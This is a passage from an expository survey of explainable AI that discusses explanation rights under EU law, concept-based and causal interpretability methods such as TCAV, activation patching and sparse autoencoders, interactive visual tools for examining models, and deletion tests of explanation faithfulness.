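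The judgment comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. The Court said that, for profiling of this kind, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company needs no causal model of the applicant's life to do this, because the explanation concerns only what the system would have done with other data. But the national court still decides whether such an explanation is enough, and the person must also be able to understand which of her data the company used. An applicant told "With a salary of $100,000, you would have got the loan" would not learn that her bank balance counted too. A single counterfactual might therefore not satisfy the duty, but several, together with a list of the data, probably would.

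The duty can also apply to companies that only calculate scores. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under the Court's earlier 2023 SCHUFA judgment, producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

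The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which can also apply when a person makes the final decision. Article 86, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so in lending it will probably apply mainly to decisions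 that are not fully automated.

The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear, but formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX and was not postponed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions that were neither postponed nor already in force began to apply on 2 August 2026.

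Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. This is an inference from the text, and a court might read it differently. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless the system's design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep an old credit model outside Article 86 for years. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

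A counterfactual would satisfy Article 86 only in part. It can show that salary was a main element of a loan decision, but it does not describe the system's role. If a loan officer sees the model's recommendation before deciding, "With a higher salary, the model would have recommended approval" does not show whether the officer usually follows the model or would have refused the loan anyway. The bank would have to explain that separately.

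## Concepts and components inside neural networks

A counterfactual explanation such as "With a salary of $100,000, you would have got the loan" makes sense to an applicant because salary is one of the model's features. In a photograph the features are pixels, which mean nothing individually. The smallest change that makes a network stop classifying a picture as a zebra may be noise too faint to see, which is correct as a counterfactual explanation but useless. Single words are better units than pixels, but scoring each word separately reveals little about how a classifier handled a phrase like "not bad", where the praise comes from the two words together.

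One alternative is to use concepts that people already have, such as stripes, and measure how much they affect the network's output. Another is to look for the parts of the network that carry out the computation. Both rely on activations, the numbers that the network's units produce as an input passes through. If a layer has 500 units, its activations for one photograph are a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space.

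### TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Users define a concept by collecting examples of it, so they are not limited to the features or classes that the network was trained on. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
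2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations f(x) in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra score h would change if the activations moved in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
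5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

A TCAV score of 1 means that a small step in the direction of "striped" would raise the zebra score for every zebra photograph. A tiny increase counts as much towards the TCAV score as a large one.

Even a randomly chosen set of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which dots seemed to matter for zebras. In two widely used networks, the concepts that passed included red for fire engines and "female" for aprons, which reflects a gender stereotype.

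Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on a task where the right answer was roughly known. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied the share of wrong captions between networks. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, since a network that still did well must have relied on the picture. The TCAV scores matched these results closely. When 50 online workers used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

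TCAV also helped explain a medical error. A network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. A doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

### When two concepts occur together

A concept direction is computed from examples, and examples of one concept often contain another. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can make TCAV scores misleading, using a network trained to classify pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's predictions, so the network had learned to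 ignore colour, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible. When the colours were balanced, the TCAV score correctly indicated that colour was irrelevant.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first records orientation, the second records colour, and the score for "vertical" depends only on the first. If most green bars are vertical, orientation helps a linear classifier to recognise green ones, and the direction it finds for "green" may be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). A step in this direction raises the first unit by 0.6, which raises the score for "vertical" in every picture. The TCAV score of "green" for "vertical" is therefore 1, although colour has no effect on the score for "vertical". It would still be 1 if the direction were (0.01, 1), because TCAV uses only the sign of the change, not its size.

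Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as the average change in the prediction when someone adds the concept to an image and leaves everything else alone:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

I is the image and C records whether the concept is present. For the bars, the effect of colour is zero, which anyone can check by recolouring them. To measure the effect of "male" on a classifier for doctors in real photographs, one would ideally replace every male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues approximate such edits with a generative model that takes the concept as an input. They report that their estimates came close to the true effect on several datasets, but warn that the generative model can be confounded too. If bicycles and cars often appear together in its training data, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle.

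The definition also assumes that one concept can change while all others stay the same, so it measures a direct effect, like a partial dependence plot for parental income that holds school funding fixed.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) accounts for how changing one concept affects the others. It combines the black box with a structural causal model of the concepts and a generator that turns concept values into an image. It scores a concept by its probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding the concept to images that lack it and get one prediction would have produced the other prediction.

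They tested it on classifiers trained on photographs of celebrities. For people without grey hair whom one classifier considered young, the probability that grey hair would have made them "old" was 0.32 overall, 0.58 for men and 0.18 for women. Glasses had almost no effect, with a probability of 0.002. For young women without make-up whom a second classifier rated unattractive, adding make-up alone reversed the rating with a probability of 0.35. In the causal model, make-up also affects whether the nose looks pointed and the eyebrows arched, and including those changes raised the probability to 0.41.

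The results differed sharply from TCAV's. For women whom the classifier rated unattractive, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995 but a probability of sufficiency of only 0.034. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts may have influenced the TCAV score. That is plausible, but the two scores also measure different things. Both would be correct if arched eyebrows raised the rating slightly for nearly everyone but hardly ever by enough to change the classification.

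The causal scores also depend on the causal model and the generator. The researchers used a language model to help choose the directions of the arrows in the causal graph, and they admit that one arrow, from gender to smiling, is debatable. The generated pictures of grey-haired people were visibly lower in quality, which may have contributed to the effect of grey hair.

### Swapping an activation between two inputs

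Concept methods show whether a network responds to an idea but not how it computes the response. To study this computation, researchers intervene on the network's components. The most common experiment, activation patching, replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another.

The technique goes back to two lines of work from 2020, one by Geiger and others and one by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Vig and colleagues took the idea from causal mediation analysis, which separates direct from indirect effects. They treat a neuron as a mediator between the input and the output, just as school funding can be a mediator between parental income and salary.

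They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. To find out how much of this change passes through a particular neuron, one would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the "nurse" sentence and note the ratio.
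2. Run it on the "man" sentence and record the neuron's activation at the word "man".
3. Run it on the "nurse" sentence again, but replace the neuron's activation at "nurse" with the recorded one and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Compare the new ratio with the one from step 1.

If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.28, this neuron alone would have doubled it, and that change is the neuron's indirect effect. The reverse experiment runs the "man" sentence with the neuron's activation from the "nurse" sentence. It measures the direct effect, which is the part that does not pass through the neuron.

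Vig and colleagues also patched attention heads, the components that control how much each word draws on the other words. They used sentences in which changing the pronoun can change which of two people it seems to refer to. The smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, and patching only 10 of them had as much effect as patching all 144. The first six heads that the search selected were in two neighbouring layers near the middle. Many of the other 134 heads also had an influence, but the search left them out because they reduced the effect. When the researchers tested neurons on the profession sentences, the strongest effects were near the input. Where bias appears to be can therefore depend on the kind of component and the sentences that researchers choose.

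### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching one component at a time identifies important parts but doesn't show what they compute together. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) therefore starts with a hypothesis in the form of a small causal model, such as an algorithm with named intermediate results, and matches each intermediate result to a group of neurons. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on an intermediate result has the same effect on the output as the matching intervention on the neurons.

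One example is a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first calculates x + y, stores the sum at some location L, and then adds z. For the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. To test the hypothesis, researchers copy the activations at L from a run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). If L holds x + y, the output should change to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

A single swap is not enough, because the output would also be 12 (1 + 5 + 6) if L held y + z. With (4, 5, 9) as the second input, the two hypotheses predict different outputs, 12 and 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. Digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. In larger networks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

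This test is stricter than probing, in which researchers train a classifier to predict a quantity from the activations. A probe might detect x + y at L even if no later layer used it, in which case the swap would leave the output at 6.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from a program with a known, tree-shaped structure. A network based on the language model BERT was right on 88% of test cases, and an older type of network on 46%. Interchange tests showed that the BERT-based network partly followed the tree, but revealed no such structure in the older network.

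Correct answers alone do not show which algorithm a network uses. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that answers every case correctly but fails the swap test for a proposed algorithm. The network may still use that algorithm if the researchers tested the wrong part of the network. It might store x + y as a combination of many neurons' activations, so that no separate group of neurons holds it. The paper's method, distributed alignment search, uses gradients to find directions in activation space and then swaps only the part of the activations along them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) incorporates such swaps into a general theory of mechanistic interpretability.

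### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Distributed alignment search requires a proposed algorithm to test, and researchers don't have one for most of what a language model does. They also cannot assign each neuron a single role, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as the unit in the section on heatmaps that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these things. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations a as a much longer list z, from which it can reconstruct them:

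z = ReLU(Wa + b), â = Vz + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c so that the reconstruction â is close to a, while a penalty keeps nearly all entries of z at zero. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, z might have 30,000 entries, of which perhaps 50 are active for any one word. Researchers call these entries features too, meaning internal features rather than input variables. They usually name an internal feature after the texts that activate it most, but the name is only a hypothesis. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that researchers often use interventions as the final test of whether such features are meaningful.

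An attribution graph shows how internal features affect one another for a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. In the resulting replacement model, they held the attention patterns fixed and added correction terms for the remaining errors. One feature's influence on another is then its activation multiplied by a weight, and the graph keeps only the strongest influences.

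When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features that respond to the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas and capital-name features together lead to features that promote "Austin". A weaker connection runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines a two-step route with a shortcut.

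The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its findings on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and inserted features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features represent the intermediate step, because the two-step account predicts this answer.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a graph shows only part of the computation. It also does not explain why the model attended to some words more than others, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed.

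### What full access does not settle

Neural networks seem ideal for causal research because researchers can rerun the same input with one thing changed. Geiger and colleagues call them closed and controlled systems, in which hidden variables don't cause their usual problems. Karimi goes further, describing mechanistic interpretability as "successful, exact causal discovery".

This is right about individual operations. Anyone with the weights can tell exactly which numbers affect which others, and can measure what a swap does to the output. But the swap may not reveal how the network normally works.

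An intervention can create activations that no input produces. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with two units whose normal activations fill a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and is centred on zero, one input might give (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Copying the first unit's activation from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Suppose a later unit becomes active only when the two activations add up to more than 1.5. Their sum never exceeds 1.42 inside the circle, so the later unit is normally inactive. After the swap the sum is 2, so the later unit becomes active and may change the output. A researcher could easily mistake this effect for part of the network's ordinary behaviour.

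*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to intervene only with values that arise in the model itself. This restriction rules out extreme values. According to Grant and colleagues, some experiments produce such values by multiplying an internal feature by up to 15. But the restriction doesn't rule out (1, 1), since each unit reaches 1 for some input. The impossible families in the school example arise in the same way.

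Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search, and found that all of them moved activations away from their normal distribution. They stress that this does not make the conclusions wrong. If the shift does not affect later layers, it is harmless for claims about the output, but it can still be harmful for claims about the steps in between. They reduced the problem in a seven-billion-parameter language model, without losing accuracy in the swap test, by adding a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to normal ones. They present this only as a first step.

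The other reason is that several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough to check nearly everything. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR calculates "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", then checks that the first holds and the second does not. Another calculates "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", then checks whether either holds. These are different computations, because when both inputs are 1, the intermediate results are 1 and 1 in the first algorithm but 0 and 0 in the second.

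Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in both of the usual ways:

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Find a part of the network that computes XOR by itself, then interpret its neurons as logic gates | 85 such parts, with 535.8 consistent interpretations each on average |
| Start from two candidate algorithms and look for neurons that match them in swap tests | 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm |

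In additional trained networks, the first search found a median of 38 explanations for the smallest networks and 910,000 for the largest, which had only five neurons per hidden layer. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

These counts overstate the disagreement. They include many cases in which the same algorithm sits in different neurons, and a network with spare capacity may contain several working copies. It is also uncertain how far results from such tiny networks apply to language models. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should have to show it. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

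Choosing the simplest explanation would not solve the problem, because no single explanation was the simplest in their experiments. More flexible ways of matching algorithms to activations make the problem worse. Grant and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and others that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful non-linear mapping can match any algorithm to a network. With such a mapping, a perfect score in a swap test would not be evidence for the algorithm.

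How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to change a model's answer needs an intervention that works, and may not care whether another account of the network fits equally well. An auditor who wants to show that a model does not use gender has a harder task, because if she disables the components that seem to represent gender and the decisions stay the same, the model may be ignoring gender or another part of the network may be performing the same function.

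## Interactive visual tools for examining models

Visual analytics is analysis in which a person and a computer work together through an interactive display. The computer calculates and draws, and the person decides what to look at next. For example, an auditor checking whether a model uses gender can rarely settle the matter with one chart. She looks at some decisions, changes an input, compares two groups, and then has a new question. Chatzimparmpas (2025), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, emphasises that analysts can then use their knowledge of the subject to improve the model.

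In the school example, the partial dependence plot for parental income is a single falling line. With an interactive display, a user could select the richer family, lower its school funding to 0.25 and watch the prediction drop from 1 to −0.75. The user could then compare rich and poor families, or put two explanations side by side to check whether they match. A programmer could do this with fixed plots, but would need more code for each new question.

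### A session with the What-If Tool

The What-If Tool, from Google Research, is a model-agnostic tool that needs only a trained model and some data. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, demonstrate it on US census data with two models that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. One model is a neural network and the other a linear classifier. A session with 500 people from the dataset might go like this:

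1. Each person appears as a dot, positioned by the two models' scores. Dots far from the diagonal are people on whom the models disagree. The user clicks on one whom only the linear model classifies as a high earner. The network's score for this person is 0.336, below the threshold of 0.5.
2. She changes the person's capital gain (profit from selling assets) from $3,411 to $20,000 and runs the models again. The network's score jumps to 0.991.
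3. She asks for the most similar person whom the network classifies as a high earner. That person is slightly younger, works longer hours and has a capital gain of $0.
4. This is puzzling, since a larger gain had raised the score. She plots the network's score against capital gain and finds that small gains lower it, while both zero and large gains go with higher scores. The linear model's score simply rises.
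5. A summary of the data shows that 90% of capital gains are zero and the rest range up to 100,000, which helps explain why the network treats zero differently.
6. Finally, she splits the results by sex. Both models are more accurate for women, but they classify a much larger share of men as high earners, as do the true labels. If she asks for equal shares, the tool raises the threshold for men and lowers it for women.

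After step 2 alone, the user might have concluded that a higher capital gain always helps. The surprising case in step 3 led her to the right plot.

The counterfactual in step 3 is a real person from the dataset, whereas the methods of Wachter and colleagues construct a new input. A real person is always plausible, but usually differs in several features at once, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. By default, the tool measures similarity by dividing each numerical difference by the feature's standard deviation and adding up the results. For a difference in a categorical feature, it uses the probability that two random people share a value. If half of the people are women, a difference in sex counts as much as a difference of half a standard deviation in age.

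By default, the tool calculates the plot in step 4 at ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest capital gains. If gains range from 0 to 100,000, the second value is about 11,000, so the curve could miss the dip at small gains unless the user chooses a narrower range. Like any partial dependence plot, the plot shows how the network uses capital gains, not what would happen to someone who sold some shares.

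Wexler and colleagues also report how people at a large technology company used the tool. One researcher examined a model already in use, noticed that the curve for a supposedly important feature was flat for every case, and found that a bug was preventing the feature from reaching the model. A software engineer found that one version of a medical model nearly always predicted higher values than another, and traced this to code that had swapped the first and last measurements. Both users confirmed the fault in the code, so these examples don't depend on anyone's impression of the tool. But they are selected successes and don't show how often users find nothing or investigate a problem that isn't there.

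The tool's designers had hoped to reach journalists and activists as well, but using it requires a trained model and a dataset, so most of its users had some experience of machine learning.

### From diagnosis to repair: explAIner

The What-If Tool can reveal a fault in a model, but the user has to repair the model elsewhere. *explAIner* (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) proposes a workflow that connects understanding a model, diagnosing its faults and refining it.

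The workflow consists of modules called explainers. An explainer takes a model in its current state, meaning its weights and settings, and returns either an explanation or a proposed change. If the user accepts the change, the model moves to a new state, and another explainer can compare the two states. Spinner and colleagues imagine a developer whose model for self-driving cars is over 99% accurate but always fails in certain situations. Using explainers, the developer finds that it fails when there are birds in the sky. The developer then tries several changes, compares the resulting models and repeats the cycle until the problem is gone.

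Eight functions support the cycle. One monitors the model's accuracy, another checks for changes in the data, and a third records the user's steps so that she can justify her decisions later.

Spinner and colleagues implemented much of this inside TensorBoard, a common dashboard for neural networks. Users can click on part of a network's diagram to read what that part does, apply LIME or another method from a toolbox, and save the results as cards for a report. Nine people, from novices to model developers, tried the system. The researchers conclude that the system leads to an informed process, but they designed the study to collect perceptions and suggestions, so it can't show that anyone built a better model.

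### Outcome-Explorer: changing a variable in a causal graph

When a user edits one feature in Outcome-Explorer, the other features can change in response, whereas in the What-If Tool they stay the same. Hoque and Mueller (2021) designed Outcome-Explorer partly for people with no training in machine learning, after interviewing ten of them. The interviewees said they try to make sense of automated decisions by repeatedly changing their answers and by wondering why a friend got a different result.

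The tool displays a causal graph with a dial on each variable. In an example about house prices, distance from the city affects industrialisation, which affects property tax, which affects the price. When the user turns the dial for distance, the change passes along the arrows to the price. If the user sets the property tax directly, the arrows leading into it fade. This represents Pearl's do-operation, and the user can reverse it with one click. The tool's equations are linear, so it could only approximate a curved relationship such as F = 2P³ in the school example.

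Outcome-Explorer uses a causal model to make the predictions itself, so the model is inherently interpretable, whereas causal dependence plots explain a separate black box. An expert builds the causal model by running a causal discovery algorithm and correcting the arrows by hand. The interface also has a "realism meter", which shows how common the chosen combination of values is in the data. This is a sensible safeguard against impossible cases, which most of the plots in earlier sections lack.

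Hoque and Mueller compared a simplified version, containing only the graph, with a SHAP display that had charts of feature scores and boxes for changing the inputs. Both used the same causal model to make predictions. Eighteen non-experts aged 19 to 35 used both displays. One task was to lower a house's price from $35,000 to $25,000 with as few and as small changes as possible.

| Average per participant | SHAP | Causal graph | Significant difference? |
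|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to variables that could not affect the outcome | 5.68 | 3.00 | yes |
| All changes | 12.74 | 10.21 | no |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.34 | 6.11 | yes |

The time taken did not differ significantly either, and participants trusted the two displays about equally.

The first row is the main evidence that people understood the model better. But the graph fades the arrows that no longer matter, so participants may simply have noticed the fading. On the other hand, the SHAP display gave the same variables a score of zero, and participants kept changing them, partly because they suspected indirect effects on other variables. That suspicion was reasonable, since a score of zero does not rule out such effects, and the graph made it easy to check.

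Participants in the study did not reach their targets with significantly fewer changes or in less time, so *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) goes too far in treating it as comparatively strong evidence that the tool improves decisions in realistic settings. The same work rightly points out that Outcome-Explorer can't assess whether its causal model contains discriminatory patterns. A wrong arrow in the graph would look as convincing as a right one. Three experts who tried the full tool wanted disclaimers that a causal relation may hold in one setting but not in others. Hoque and Mueller also limit the graph to about seven variables, far fewer than many real models use.

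### Comparing explanations with each other

Showing several explanations together can reveal conflicts that a user would otherwise miss. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) describes SAInT, a tool that combines LIME and SHAP with a global analysis of how much each feature contributes to the variation in a model's output. Schuler demonstrates it on a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. LIME ranks sex and passenger class as the most important features for two passengers, while the global analysis ranks class, age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard highest, and sex lower.

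One possible reason is that the model receives sex as two separate inputs, "female" and "male". The global method varies each input independently, so it would include passengers who are both or neither. A user who relied on the global ranking to remove weak features might therefore discard one that matters a lot for real passengers.

VisAgreement (Silva and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive display for examining disagreement between explanations. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) say in *XALIGN* that VisAgreement handles only local feature attributions. Their tool, XALIGN, also covers if–then rules, which are often closer to how specialists reason.

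XALIGN works with random forests. It divides each feature's range into bins and draws three heatmaps, one each for TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME. A cell's colour shows whether values in that bin raise or lower the score for a chosen class. A square on top of the cell shows how many of the forest's rules for that class include the bin. Users look for agreement and conflict, then decide whether the patterns are plausible given what they know about the subject.

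Kathirgamanathan and colleagues trained a forest on the German credit data to identify bad credit risks. All three attribution methods linked savings of less than 100 Deutschmarks to a higher risk, and the rules supported this. For "other installment plans", the three methods agreed, but the rules indicated the opposite effect. For age, Kernel SHAP showed hardly any effect except among the youngest applicants, whereas the other two methods also showed a lower risk in several older groups.

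Neither agreement nor conflict is easy to interpret. TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods. The size of a square depends on the number of rules, not on how many cases they affect, and a split deep in a tree may produce a rule that applies to very few cases. In a second example, on clouds, the forest used a height variable in many rules for all three classes, but the heatmaps were mostly pale. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues explain that the forest often splits on this variable, but the splits don't push its predictions strongly towards any one class.

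If a specialist finds a pattern implausible given what she knows, the explanation may be wrong, the model may have learned something false, or she may be mistaken. XALIGN can direct her attention to the pattern, but she needs other evidence to decide which.

Two visualisation experts and one meteorologist evaluated XALIGN in individual sessions. All three agreed that they could identify the important features and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who had less experience with explainable AI, found it harder to connect the rules with the scores. This matters because XALIGN is meant for specialists like the meteorologist. The study did not compare XALIGN with a competing tool, and nobody has yet tested whether it helps people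 improve a model.

### ExCritique: checking written explanations and their scores

Multimodal models can explain their answers about images in fluent sentences. Nobody can read thousands of these explanations, so developers often let other models score them, and those scores can also be wrong. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, built a tool for examining both. It displays three scores between 0 and 1:

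- Visual Fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms when it looks at the image.
- Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives, after software has hidden the answers themselves in the text.
- Concept Attribution is the share of relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.

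Users can select a range on each score's distribution, for example to find explanations with high Contrastiveness but low Visual Fidelity. They can then open a case and see how the tool arrived at each score.

In one case, a model asked to name the relationship between a cow and a sheep answered "symbiotic" instead of the correct "competitive". Its explanation still got a perfect Concept Attribution score because it mentioned both animals. The scoring model rated the text's support for "symbiotic" at 0.915 and for "competitive" at 0.995. The Contrastiveness score was therefore 0.915/(0.915 + 0.995), or about 0.48, which correctly indicates that the explanation fits both answers.

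A low score can also be misleading, even when the explanation is wrong. In another case, a model wrongly described a black shirt as white, and Contrastiveness was close to zero. The software had hidden the colour words, which left almost nothing to judge, so a correct explanation might have scored just as low.

None of the three scores measures faithfulness. The model chooses its answer first and writes the explanation afterwards, so even an accurate description of the image may be unrelated to how the model chose that answer.

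Sixteen people with machine learning experience, mostly doctoral students, had ten minutes each with ExCritique and a spreadsheet-like display of the same information to find problems in the explanations or scores. They flagged 2.44 cases on average with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet, a statistically significant difference. They also gave ExCritique higher ratings for understanding the quality of the explanations and the performance of the scores. Ratings for efficiency, transparency and trust did not differ significantly, and the spreadsheet scored slightly better on a standard usability questionnaire.

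Hossain and colleagues did not check whether the flagged cases were real errors, so ExCritique may have helped people find more problems or merely made them more suspicious. The researchers expect the advantage to grow as users become familiar with the tool, but a ten-minute task is too short to test this.

### When people misread the display

Interactive displays help only users who read them correctly, and Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that even data scientists misread explanation displays and trusted them too much. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) describes some common problems. Users may read a feature's value from a dot's position when the plot shows it by colour. They may also draw a conclusion that the plot is poorly suited to support, or one too vague to check.

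One tool helps users check their reading of a plot by having them type in what they think it shows. A language model turns this into a precise statement, and the tool highlights the relevant parts of the plot or draws a better one. In one example, a user looks at a scatter plot and writes that blood pressure contributes to the progression of diabetes in most patients. The tool restates this as a claim that more patients have positive than negative scores for blood pressure. A new plot, which makes it easier to compare the numbers of patients, shows that the claim is false.

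In a preliminary study with 25 people recruited online, 84% called the additional visualisations "very helpful". A more informative result is that when participants had failed to recognise a statement as false, they noticed the error 56% of the time after seeing the new visualisations. Some of this improvement may have come from looking a second time.

### Does interaction improve understanding?

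The claim is plausible, but few studies test it directly. Chatzimparmpas reviewed 542 papers on visualisation for trust in AI and found that 196 contained no evaluation and only 27 contained a comparative one. Interviews with experts can show whether they can use a display and what confuses them, but not that they would have made more mistakes without it.

Even the controlled comparisons measured different things. In Hoque and Mueller's study, participants could change the inputs with both displays, so the study measured the value of the causal graph, not of interaction. The ExCritique study comes closer to isolating the value of interaction, because the spreadsheet contained the same kinds of information but had no interactive filtering or linked views. The estimated benefit was 0.75 additional flagged cases in ten minutes (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.47), so the true benefit could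 be substantial or close to zero.

The studies are also too small to rule out benefits they did not detect. With 16 or 18 participants, only a fairly large difference is likely to be statistically significant. Outcome-Explorer might still save people some time, and ExCritique might still make them somewhat more efficient.

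## Tests of whether explanations are correct and useful

Some tests of explanations measure faithfulness, while others measure plausibility or usefulness, which are easy to confuse with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and usefulness is how much it helps someone with a task, such as catching the model's mistakes.

An explanation can be plausible, faithful or useful without having the other two qualities. The story that the Amidar agent dodged its enemies was plausible but false. A heatmap that marks the snow behind a wolf may look wrong and still be faithful to the model. A printout of all a network's weights is perfectly faithful but almost useless. An unfaithful explanation may help by accident if it draws a doctor's attention to a symptom that both she and the model had ignored.

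Asking experts whether an explanation looks right tests only its plausibility. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out that an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model relies on a pattern nobody knows about yet. Experts may also accept an incorrect explanation and adjust their beliefs to fit it.

### Deletion tests

Researchers most often test faithfulness by deletion, as in the comparison of heatmaps for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, a few at a time, and record how quickly the prediction changes. One method's ranking counts as more faithful than another's if removing its top features changes the prediction faster.

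The result of removing features depends on what replaces them. For the family with P = 1 and F = 2 in the school example, replacing school funding with the average of 1.125 lowers the prediction by 0.875, and replacing it with the poorer family's 0.25 lowers it by 1.75. Neither altered family exists in the example. A network that has never seen a cat with a grey square on its face may give such a picture a low score because the square hides evidence for "cat" or because the picture is unlike those it was trained on.

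Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this with a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which also removes the features from the training data and trains a new model. Because the new model has learned from data with the same gaps, a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) object in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often need explanations for models they can't access, and so can't retrain.

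Retraining also changes the test so that it measures how much information the data contain without a feature, which can differ from how much the original model relies on that feature. If we remove funding from the school data and retrain, the new model can predict perfectly from income, using 2P − 1. If we remove income instead, it can predict perfectly from funding. We would conclude that neither feature matters, although the original model f uses both.

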